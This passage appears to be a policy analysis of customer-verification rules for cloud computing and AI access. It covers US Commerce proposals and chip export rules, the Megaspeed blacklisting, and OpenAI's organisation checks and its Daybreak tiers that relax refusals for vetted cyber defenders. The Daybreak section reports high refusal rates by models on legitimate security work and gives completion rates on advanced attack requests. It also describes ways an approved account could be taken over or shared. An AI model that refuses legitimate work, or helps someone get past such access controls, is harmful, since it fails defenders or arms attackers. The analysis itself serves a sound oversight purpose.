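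Under the proposal, a violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Because these penalties apply to breaches of the rule, a provider would have a strong reason to document its procedures but less reason to check anything those procedures don't cover.

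### Reports on large AI training runs

The proposal has a separate reporting rule for AI training. A provider would have to report any transaction in which a foreign person could train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Foreign resellers would report to their American provider, which would pass the report on. Being aware that such a transaction is highly probable would count as knowing about it, so a provider could not avoid the duty by refusing to look.

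The report would name the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, estimate the number of operations in the training run, give the run's start and end dates, and describe how the developer protects the finished model from theft. The department did not propose a number of operations that would trigger a report. It planned to publish the technical conditions later and update them as AI developed.

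This resembles Egan and Heim's idea, but a project's size would trigger a report instead of an identity check. Even a foreign customer renting one small server would face the identity check, but neither requirement would apply to an American developer training the largest model in the world for itself.

### An exemption for providers that watch for abuse

A provider could ask to be excused from the CIP requirements if it ran a programme to detect and prevent abuse. Under the programme, the provider would look for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or complaints from victims, and respond by contacting the customer, restricting payment methods or closing the account. The provider's board, a board committee or a senior manager would have to approve the programme. The Commerce Secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators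 and shared data with other providers in ways that protect privacy.

The exemption would not cover reports on AI training, and the Secretary could withdraw it at any time. The trade is sensible because account activity can reveal a hijacked account that passed every identity check. However, investigators who trace an attack to an exempt provider might find a detailed record of what the account did but no verified name.

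### Costs and objections

The department estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate assumes about 25 providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most of them do not resell cloud services.

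The department expected identification, verification and record-keeping to take an employee 20 minutes per customer on average. That is plausible for a company with a clear register entry, but it seems short for a trust with foreign owners. The estimates include the time of providers' managers and lawyers, but not foreign resellers' compliance costs or the cost of delays to honest customers. The department lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits.

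Before drafting the rule, the department asked for views in 2021 and received 21 responses, which it summarised and answered in the proposal. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and many wanted broad record-keeping. The department limited verification to foreigners because the 2021 order did. This created the problem of deciding who is foreign.

Some commenters objected that the checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports the objection without answering it directly. A partial answer is that an attacker using a false name still has to pay and connect, so investigators would have payment details and IP addresses to follow after an attack, though these would do less to prevent one.

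Many commenters worried about cost, so the department let each provider design a CIP to suit its size and risks. Others asked it to respect European and Californian privacy laws. The department answered that these laws either did not protect the information or allowed exceptions for collecting it. Some commenters saw exemptions as a way to avoid needless expense, while others saw them as contrary to the order's purpose. The department kept the exemptions but required providers to apply for them.

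The department then took comments on the draft itself until 29 April 2024. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accepted the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but argued that the proposed solutions would be ineffective because of several deficiencies. The department would normally answer such criticism when it issued a final rule.

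### Legal status at the end of 2026

No final rule or formal withdrawal is publicly known. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an unofficial index, lists the document as a proposed rule with no matching final rule. A proposed rule is not binding, so American cloud providers have no duty under it to verify their foreign customers.

The proposal's legal basis has also weakened. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the source of the reports on AI training and the instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers. The identity checks come from the 2021 order. PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) reports that the president extended the emergency behind that order through 1 April 2027. The department could still try to finish the identity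 checks, but it would probably need a new legal basis for the AI reports.

*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the November 2026 interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. That rule is a separate measure under export law and does not finalize the 2024 proposal.

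## Export licences and rented access to AI chips

US export law already controls who may receive the most advanced AI chips, whether or not the 2024 cloud proposal takes effect. An exporter that needs a licence must tell the Commerce Department which company will receive the hardware. But the recipient can rent out the chips over the internet, so the people who use them may work for a different company in another country.

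Suppose Brindle Point, an invented data-centre operator in Malaysia, buys 2,000 chips. It rents them to Harrow Lane, which passes the capacity on to a software company in Shenzhen. The chips stay in Malaysia, so no customs form changes. Brindle Point is the buyer, Harrow Lane is the account holder, and the Shenzhen company has account control. Even a perfect check on the buyer would show only that Brindle Point is a real Malaysian company and has the chips in its data centre, not that the Shenzhen company controls the account.

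### How renting escaped export control

Export law developed around things that cross borders, such as goods, software and technical knowledge. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the rules because the provider sends the user none of these, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

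In October 2023 the bureau extended its chip controls to exports anywhere in the world that were "for" a company headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the bureau did not expressly state whether this covered chips that a Chinese company rented in a third country. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among the top importers.

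The bureau issued a narrower warning in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it told suppliers to treat a cloud provider that trained AI models for Chinese-headquartered companies as a red flag to investigate. The concern was that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. For ordinary commercial rentals, a chip seller's file on its buyer could be complete and honest without showing who was renting the chips.

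### Tested chips and self-described users

The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for information about renters in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips. The bureau previously presumed that it would deny licences for these exports, but it now considers applications case by case if the exporter supplies certain certifications.

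A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Subject | What the exporter must provide | Main source of the evidence |
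|---|---|---|
| American supply | Sales figures and data showing that exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity, and that China and Macau will receive at most half as much of the product's computing power as US customers | The exporter |
| Prohibited uses | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will get remote access | The exporter |
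| KYC checks | A description of how the recipient will keep prohibited users out | The recipient |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud users in China and seven other places, or with headquarters or an ultimate parent there | The recipient, or another party to the deal |
| Trained models | Verification that cloud users will not pass model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to undisclosed users without permission | The recipient, if necessary |
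| Physical security | A description of the recipient's security | The exporter, presumably from the recipient |
| Chip performance | A certificate that the chips match the application | An independent laboratory |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. It may not benefit from the export beyond its fee, and no company from China or another restricted country may control it. The laboratory chooses a sample from each shipment, so the exporter cannot hand it specially prepared chips. The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, which is a common weakness of auditing, but the bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

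The rule sets no comparable standard for evidence about users. A recipient could describe its KYC procedures well and then ignore them, as a dishonest reseller could under the 2024 proposal. The list of remote users is also least likely to include the users who matter most. If the Shenzhen company rents through a front company in Singapore and hides the connection, the recipient may list neither. When the exporter must verify what cloud users will do, it can do so through the recipient, which has an interest in the sale.

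The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, which could include intelligence or a visit. These checks could be a serious safeguard, but that depends on what officials choose to do. The exporter must obtain outside proof of the hardware, but it can submit the parties' own account of the users unless the bureau investigates.

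A practical reason for the difference is that a laboratory can measure a chip before it leaves the country, but nobody can know for certain who will use it next year. Still, the bureau could have required an outside auditor to examine the recipient's customer checks. It expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to attach a list of users, but not to investigate them.

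The licensing record gives some reason for concern. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A New York Times investigation also found approved companies with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Officials may have known about these ties and approved the sales anyway, so the approvals do not prove that applicants hid anything.

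None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The lists of remote users have therefore had little testing in practice.

### The November rule on rented chips

Ten months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security made renting itself a reason to require a licence. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the bureau takes comments. The bureau released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November.

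The rule concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides, or will provide, such companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, citing TechCrunch. If the Shenzhen company used all 2,000 of Brindle Point's H200s, it would be far above the threshold.

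The bureau adds together the computing at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as one. This makes it harder to avoid the threshold by spreading a job across one operator's buildings. But a company could rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators and have 2,100 in total, while each operator stayed below the threshold. Each operator would have no obvious way to learn about the other two contracts.

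The rule also covers indirect access. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a licence may be necessary when a customer elsewhere trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Besides keeping an accurate file on Harrow Lane, Brindle Point would therefore need to know what Harrow Lane does with the chips and for whom.

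The duty also continues after delivery. If Brindle Point starts with ordinary customers and later rents enough capacity to the Shenzhen company, it must get permission, even though the chips have not moved. An exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement, according to National Law Review. This is better than a record that nobody reviews after filing, but it still relies on the operator to notice the change and disclose it.

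Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there too high. The bureau exempts recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided the exporter reports each month on the parties and their ultimate parents. A recipient would therefore benefit from falsely claiming to be American, as it would have under the 2024 proposal.

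### How a supplier establishes headquarters and ownership

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. According to National Law Review, an exporter that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use should obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. Neither that account nor Katten's mentions a specific document that would prove where a customer is headquartered.

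A customer's certification alone is probably not enough, since the exporter should have records of ownership checks. However, the bureau's older KYC guidance generally lets an exporter accept a customer's statements unless there is a red flag or a specific duty to look further. It is unclear how much a data centre must do to check the statements in its own file. If the data centre copies Harrow Lane's declaration into a form and sends it to the chip supplier, the supplier has a record from another company but no independent evidence.

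If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, or cannot, the supplier must resolve this red flag before shipping. Katten describes this as a presumption that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The presumption gives data centres a strong reason to answer, because they may not get the chips if they don't. It does less to prevent false answers, since a data centre that invents complete customer records may look better to the supplier than an honest one with gaps.

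A company's headquarters and its owner can also be in different countries. Suppose the cousin who owns most of Harrow Lane lives in Shanghai, while Petrie runs the company from Britain for British customers. The supplier's records should mention the cousin, because the required diligence covers ownership by people in China. But the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The cousin is not a company, so the cousin's shares alone would probably not trigger the requirement.

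A company register may not settle the question either, because a registered office can be an accountant's address. Better evidence would include tax records, consolidated accounts that name a parent company, or board papers that show where directors make decisions. After the bureau's earlier guidance of June 2026, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to analyse ultimate beneficial ownership too. This analysis helps identify the people behind a front company, provided some of the evidence comes from outside the company.

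Katten also recommends that data centres obtain statements about how customers will use the chips, prohibit resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit. The audit right is the most useful of these for corroboration because it could let Brindle Point examine Harrow Lane's invoices and customer accounts. Harrow Lane keeps these records for its own business and would find them harder to falsify than a one-page declaration.

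### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia hardware and rented it out. On 23 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover, and the bureau will refuse applications by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

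Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the bureau cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Officials can find such a risk without proving that any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged the company when it was listed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

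NextShark cites a Bloomberg review of trade records that put Megaspeed's hardware purchases at about $4.6 billion, and reports that Megaspeed rented much of the hardware to Alibaba. Megaspeed began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. That history could have prompted a seller to ask who owned the company, though a Chinese origin does not establish who controlled it later.

Commerce officials opened their inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales for diversion, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal no-sell list the next month, about 17 months before the government listed it. During that time, another supplier searching the Entity List would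 not have found Megaspeed.

Three matters remain in dispute or under investigation: where the chips went, who used them and who controls Megaspeed. Each would need different evidence.

Nvidia's sales records could independently confirm which hardware Megaspeed bought, but they cannot show whether anyone later moved the chips to China. An inspector could compare the serial numbers on Nvidia's invoices with the machines in Megaspeed's data centres. Missing machines would not prove smuggling, because Megaspeed might have resold them lawfully, but it would have to account for them.

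If Alibaba rented chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, that would not be smuggling, and many companies believed such rentals were lawful. The bureau now argues that a licence was already required if a Chinese-headquartered company was a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of its computing. Alibaba's exact share could therefore matter a great deal, and rental contracts, payments and sign-in records could show it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable.

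Investigators could compare Megaspeed's share register with 7Road's accounts to see whether 7Road, its former parent, had really sold its interest. Bank and loan records might be more revealing, because they could show who funded Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, and Megaspeed cannot rewrite records that its lenders keep. Eastland and Diaz report that the government has spent more than a year investigating Megaspeed's ownership structure. The government has published no finding on who controls the company.

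Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client and suggested that the company had sold to shell companies that passed the chips on, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). His suggestion is an accusation, not a finding. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Bloomberg identified as Alibaba's Singapore unit, and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

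Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that Megaspeed's listing may have little effect on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because the bureau left out a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods. The bureau rejects this, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so his objection largely doesn't apply to those chips. Even if the listing does cover a chip, a supplier that only searches for names would miss a new company under the same control.

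### Checking where the chips are

Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. In one method, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key that nobody should be able to copy. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

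A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away (200 × 10 ÷ 2). It therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network might be congested. The operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster, so a quick reply is good independent evidence of the chip's location as long as the key is secure.

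Electricity use is a cruder check. An H200 can draw about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would draw 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If a site claimed to run that many while its meter showed one megawatt, most of the chips would have to be idle or somewhere else. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. The power company's meter readings could corroborate part of those disclosures.

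Both methods would help find smuggled chips, but Brindle Point's 2,000 chips would pass either one. They are in Malaysia and running at full power, as the operator claims, while the Shenzhen company decides what they compute. To find that company, someone would have to examine the customer accounts, the payments and the work the chips are doing.

### Objections and proposals in Congress

Lawyers for affected companies question whether the bureau has the power to regulate rentals. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use through cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed that authority. The bill had not become law when the bureau issued the November rule, and a company challenging the rule could cite this history against it. If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill,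 supporters will have to reintroduce it.

WilmerHale also considers the threshold of 12 million TPP notably low, at less than half of what President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export as a small order without a licence. The bureau never enforced that rule and has rescinded it. A low threshold covers more small clusters, but it also puts more honest data centres through the checks.

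Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need information about their customers' customers that their existing contracts give them no right to obtain. Harrow Lane might have a good reason to refuse to provide it, such as a promise of confidentiality to its own clients. Brindle Point could then lose its chip supply even if none of those clients was Chinese.

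Data centres that already provided restricted companies with significant computing before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear which arrangements qualify. The rule also exempts computing that only runs commercial recommender systems, such as product suggestions in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. But Katten points to a passage in the rule's introduction that would still require operators serving such systems to have a licence after 90 days. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify these points afterwards.

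Congress may act sooner through the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers from both parties circulated possible chip provisions in November, and that House leaders of both parties supported including some restrictions. One candidate, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Another, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required location checks on exported chips. These were still proposals on 1 December 2026.

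## OpenAI's organisation checks and its cybersecurity access programme

A company that runs its own AI model receives every sign-in and request, whereas a data-centre operator may never deal with the people who use its chips. The company can therefore check customers when they apply and again when something about the account changes. OpenAI now does both for some customers. In 2025 it began by checking one person's identity card per organisation, and by late 2026 it was also checking company records, security devices and account settings.

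### From one identity card to two checks

Businesses can connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API). OpenAI calls a customer's API account an organisation, even if only one person uses it. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization, which gave access to more advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that applicants needed a valid government ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. It already used Persona, an identity-checking company, to screen new sign-ups against sanctions lists.

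OpenAI's 2025 organisation check established very little about the organisation. OpenAI could not have learned anything about Harrow Lane or Petrie's authority from her passport, and a contractor could have verified the same account with his own passport. One person could also verify about four organisations a year.

By October 2026, OpenAI had separated the business check from the identity check. According to its *API Organization Verification*, some products require one check and others require both, while advertisers need only the business check.

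| Step | Claim it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may compare the company's name, address and registration or tax number with official records | The company exists | Whether the applicant has anything to do with it |
| The applicant shows authority to complete the verification, if OpenAI asks | The applicant may act for the company | Whether the company later withdraws that authority |
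| The applicant photographs an original, physical government ID | The named person exists | Whether the ID is a good forgery |
| The applicant takes a selfie, if OpenAI asks | The applicant is the person on the ID | Who will use the account afterwards |
| Each person may verify only one account or organisation | One person is not fronting for many accounts | Whether several people are fronting for one controller |

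The business check fills the largest gap in the 2025 version, though its value depends on how the official register got its entries. Proof of authority matters just as much because it is the only step that connects a real person to a real company. OpenAI asks for it only in some cases, so two organisations with the same verified status may have faced different checks. The kind of proof also matters. A letter on Harrow Lane's own notepaper would add little, but a Companies House entry naming Petrie as a director would at least come from outside the application.

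OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and photocopies of IDs. This would stop the thief who has only a scan of Petrie's passport, unless he can make a convincing physical forgery from it. The rule is simple to apply, but it also excludes mobile driving licences and digital ID cards, some of which carry the issuer's digital signature and may be harder to fake than a plastic card in a photograph.

The limit on verifications is stricter than the old 90-day rule, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify several accounts. A group that recruits ten people with genuine passports could still pass verification ten times. The limit may also mean that an honest founder with two companies has to ask a colleague to verify the second.

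### What control of a domain adds

Harrow Lane can also prove that it controls its internet domain. OpenAI gives the company a code, and an administrator publishes it in the domain's DNS records, part of the public directory that computers use to find websites and mail servers. OpenAI then looks up the code. An employee with a mailbox at the domain normally can't edit these records, so this is better evidence than the email address in Harrow Lane's original filing.

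However, a thief who registers a domain that looks like Harrow Lane's would pass the check, because the thief does control that domain. The check helps to identify the company only if OpenAI knows from another source which domain is Harrow Lane's. A completed domain verification also does not expire, so it would still stand if Harrow Lane let its domain lapse and a stranger bought it.

Domain verification is mainly used to support single sign-on, in which employees reach OpenAI through their employer's sign-in system. It does not by itself give anyone access to an API organisation or a ChatGPT workspace, the shared area where a company's staff use ChatGPT. If Harrow Lane sets up single sign-on, it can shut out a dismissed employee without waiting for OpenAI to hear about the dismissal. Single sign-on does more for account control than the domain check, but it depends on Harrow Lane keeping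 its staff list up to date.

### Who gets fewer refusals

OpenAI trains its models to refuse many requests about hacking, and separate filters block others before the model answers. These safeguards also hinder people who defend computer systems, because a tester who needs working attack code may phrase the request exactly as a criminal would. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

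OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes safeguards for people and companies that OpenAI has vetted. At first, OpenAI let individuals verify their identity on a dedicated web page and let enterprises request access for their whole team. The programme later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity initiative. When Daybreak launched, CyberScoop described it as having three levels of model. Since August 2026, there have been two tiers above ordinary access.

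- Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a repair works. Individuals and organisations can apply.
- Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity. It covers authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply, and they need separate approval.

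By the end of November, OpenAI was keeping standard safeguards for Blue users of its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and relaxing them only for Red users. Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model.

The tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote and ran this test itself. The test covers only the riskiest kind of work, so Blue may help much more with everyday tasks. But on requests like these, a criminal would gain almost nothing by taking over a Blue account and a great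 deal by taking over a Red one.

OpenAI considers the applicant's risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, as well as the applicant's identity. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI cannot corroborate that permission from a passport. It could do so by confirming a letter from the client with the client, but this would be slow to do for every job.

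### An individual applies for Blue

Suppose Idris Vane, a fictional freelance security tester, wants Blue access to analyse malware. He must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan, and he must complete the remaining steps in a fixed order.

1. Vane switches on Advanced Account Security, an optional setting that replaces his password with passkeys. A passkey is a cryptographic secret stored on a phone, a computer or a separate security key. He registers at least two ways to sign in. One must work across devices, and at least one must be a physical security key.
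2. He saves a set of recovery keys, which are codes for getting back into the account. OpenAI signs him out everywhere, and he signs in again with a passkey or security key.
3. He completes the identity check through Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says OpenAI looks at a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the health of his device.
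4. He selects the physical key that he will use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI reviews the application, which it may still refuse.

Vane sensibly secures the account before he shows his ID, so a thief with his old password cannot sign in after he passes the check.

Vane could also sign in with a passkey stored in a password manager, but the manager may copy the secret to his other devices. OpenAI therefore does not count such a passkey as the physical key for Daybreak.

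When Vane registers his security key, it sends signed information about its model, a process called attestation. OpenAI verifies the signature, so it does not have to rely on Vane's word that he has bought a suitable key. This independent second record corroborates the claim that the key belongs to a model built to keep its secret inside, but it does not identify the person holding the key. OpenAI can also exclude particular models, and currently does not accept the TrustKey T110 or T120.

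The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reported that members of OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme would have to use Advanced Account Security by 1 June 2026, and that a pair of hardware keys would cost $68. OpenAI later announced that individuals would need a hardware key from 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October.

### Lost keys and lapsed settings

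A strong sign-in method is of limited use if an attacker can persuade the support desk to reset the account. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* says that the setting disables recovery by email and text message. Support staff cannot reset the password, switch the setting off or change the sign-in methods to restore access. If Vane loses one key, he can use another he has registered. If he loses them all, he can enter a single-use recovery key and complete the recovery after 48 hours. Without a recovery key, he may lose the account permanently.

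The two-day wait gives the real account holder time to notice if someone else has started a recovery. But a recovery key is a code that a thief can copy, unlike the secret in a security key, and starting a recovery does not by itself end Daybreak approval. A thief who found Vane's recovery keys and waited might therefore take over his account with its approval intact, provided the account still met the security requirements. Vane would need to guard the codes as carefully as his security key.

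OpenAI can withdraw Vane's approval if he switches off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying hardware key on the account. Correcting the settings does not restore his approval; he must repeat identity proofing, and OpenAI then reviews his application again. This is a useful safeguard because a new controller might well change the security settings, and would then have to match Vane's ID and face. An honest user who removes a broken key before adding its replacement would also have to repeat the process.

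Losing an eligible paid plan can also end access, even though a missed payment reveals little about who controls an account. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user describes losing approval in July 2026 for this reason alone. After paying for a new plan, the user tried several times to verify and received neither an approval nor a clear refusal.

None of these triggers would catch Vane if he sold the account and handed over the security key, because the settings would stay the same. OpenAI's monitoring might still reveal the change of user.

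### A company applies

Petrie wants an employee to look for flaws in the software that runs Harrow Lane's laboratory instruments. Any employee can start the company's application for cybersecurity access, but an administrator must approve and submit it. A single approval from OpenAI covers both the API and the company's use of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI may ask about the company's security expertise, the work it plans and the workspace it expects to use.

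For enterprise customers, OpenAI may verify the organisation as a whole instead of checking an individual's ID. It can therefore approve Harrow Lane without checking the identity of the employee Harrow Lane chooses to write the requests.

Approval alone does not give Harrow Lane's staff access to Daybreak, which is off by default. In ChatGPT and Codex, an administrator switches it on for chosen roles. On the API, an organisation owner enables it for a specific project, which is a subdivision of the account with its own keys. The automatically created default project is not eligible, and project owners cannot change the setting unless they are also organisation owners.

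An API key is a string of characters that software sends with each request. If Harrow Lane enables Daybreak only for its security project, someone who steals the API key used by its customer website cannot use it to access Daybreak. Enabling Daybreak for a single project is more practical than what OpenAI wanted in June 2026, which was for customers to reserve an entire organisation or workspace for internal security work.

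Project permissions limit what someone can do with a stolen key, but they don't show who is using a key that has the necessary permissions. If Petrie emails the security project's key to an outside contractor, the contractor's requests still come from an approved project of an approved company. OpenAI forbids resale and use by outsiders, but the ban doesn't show whether a customer complies. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires the company to connect from internet addresses on an approved list. A key copied to another network would then fail unless whoever held it could send requests through the company's network.

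The hardware-key requirement applies to individual applicants, so it would not cover Harrow Lane's employee under the company's approval. Advanced Account Security is also unavailable on enterprise-managed accounts. OpenAI says that Red requires stronger verification and access controls, and a company can require security keys through its own sign-in system. But the published device rules are most precise for individual Blue users, who get far less access than Red organisations. Protection for Red, the more valuable tier, depends more on each customer's own administrators.

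OpenAI also lets approved partners build the models into security products and managed services through its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. These partners are in effect authorised resellers, and OpenAI presumably has to rely on them for much of what it knows about the final users.

### The error of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, individuals who had passed the checks began to report that their Blue access had disappeared. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user said they had been approved on 11 August and another said they had lost access after one day. OpenAI first blamed a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users" and asked them to verify again. It later wrote that it had corrected a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected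 accounts. It called this "our error" and apologised.

Some users then failed the new check. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) was written by a user who had used the programme for more than a month before the withdrawal. Support told the user to reapply, and the new check found the user unverified or ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. In the first thread, another user reported three rejections, after which the page allowed no more attempts.

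These posts don't show how common the problem was. People who passed the second check had little reason to post, and OpenAI has not published the number of affected accounts. The failures have at least two plausible explanations. The original fault may have let through people who should not have passed, in which case some of the later refusals were correct, or the new check may have been faulty. OpenAI does not explain individual decisions, so neither the users nor readers of their posts can tell which happened.

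In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user describes recording the traffic between a browser and OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's system listed both the person and the paid plan as eligible before and after the check, but afterwards it also recorded the verification as failed. The user conceded that Persona's message confirmed only that the form was complete, and did not prove that Persona had approved the application. The user asked Support whether the failure in OpenAI's records matched Persona's final result. Support replied several times that it could not override decisions, although the user had not asked for an override.

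Another user in the same thread had held access since April through a work account that could not use Advanced Account Security. At Support's suggestion, this user opened a personal account, but failed Persona's check. OpenAI gave no reason, though the limit of one verification per person might explain the failure, since the user had already passed on another account. If so, two reasonable security rules together excluded someone OpenAI had already approved.

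### Results that nobody can override

Similar complaints about organisation verification go back to 2025. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a user with a broken phone camera ran out of time and could not renew the expired link. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, Mike wrote that Persona had verified his documents but OpenAI still refused access. In November 2025, vb (2025) announced on the forum that the team had deployed another fix for verification problems.

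*Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch* describes a company's check that an employee started from his or her own account, using the ID of the company's authorised representative. The system correctly rejected the check because the person in front of the camera was not the person on the ID. But the company reported that afterwards no owner could restart the process, including the representative whose ID it was.

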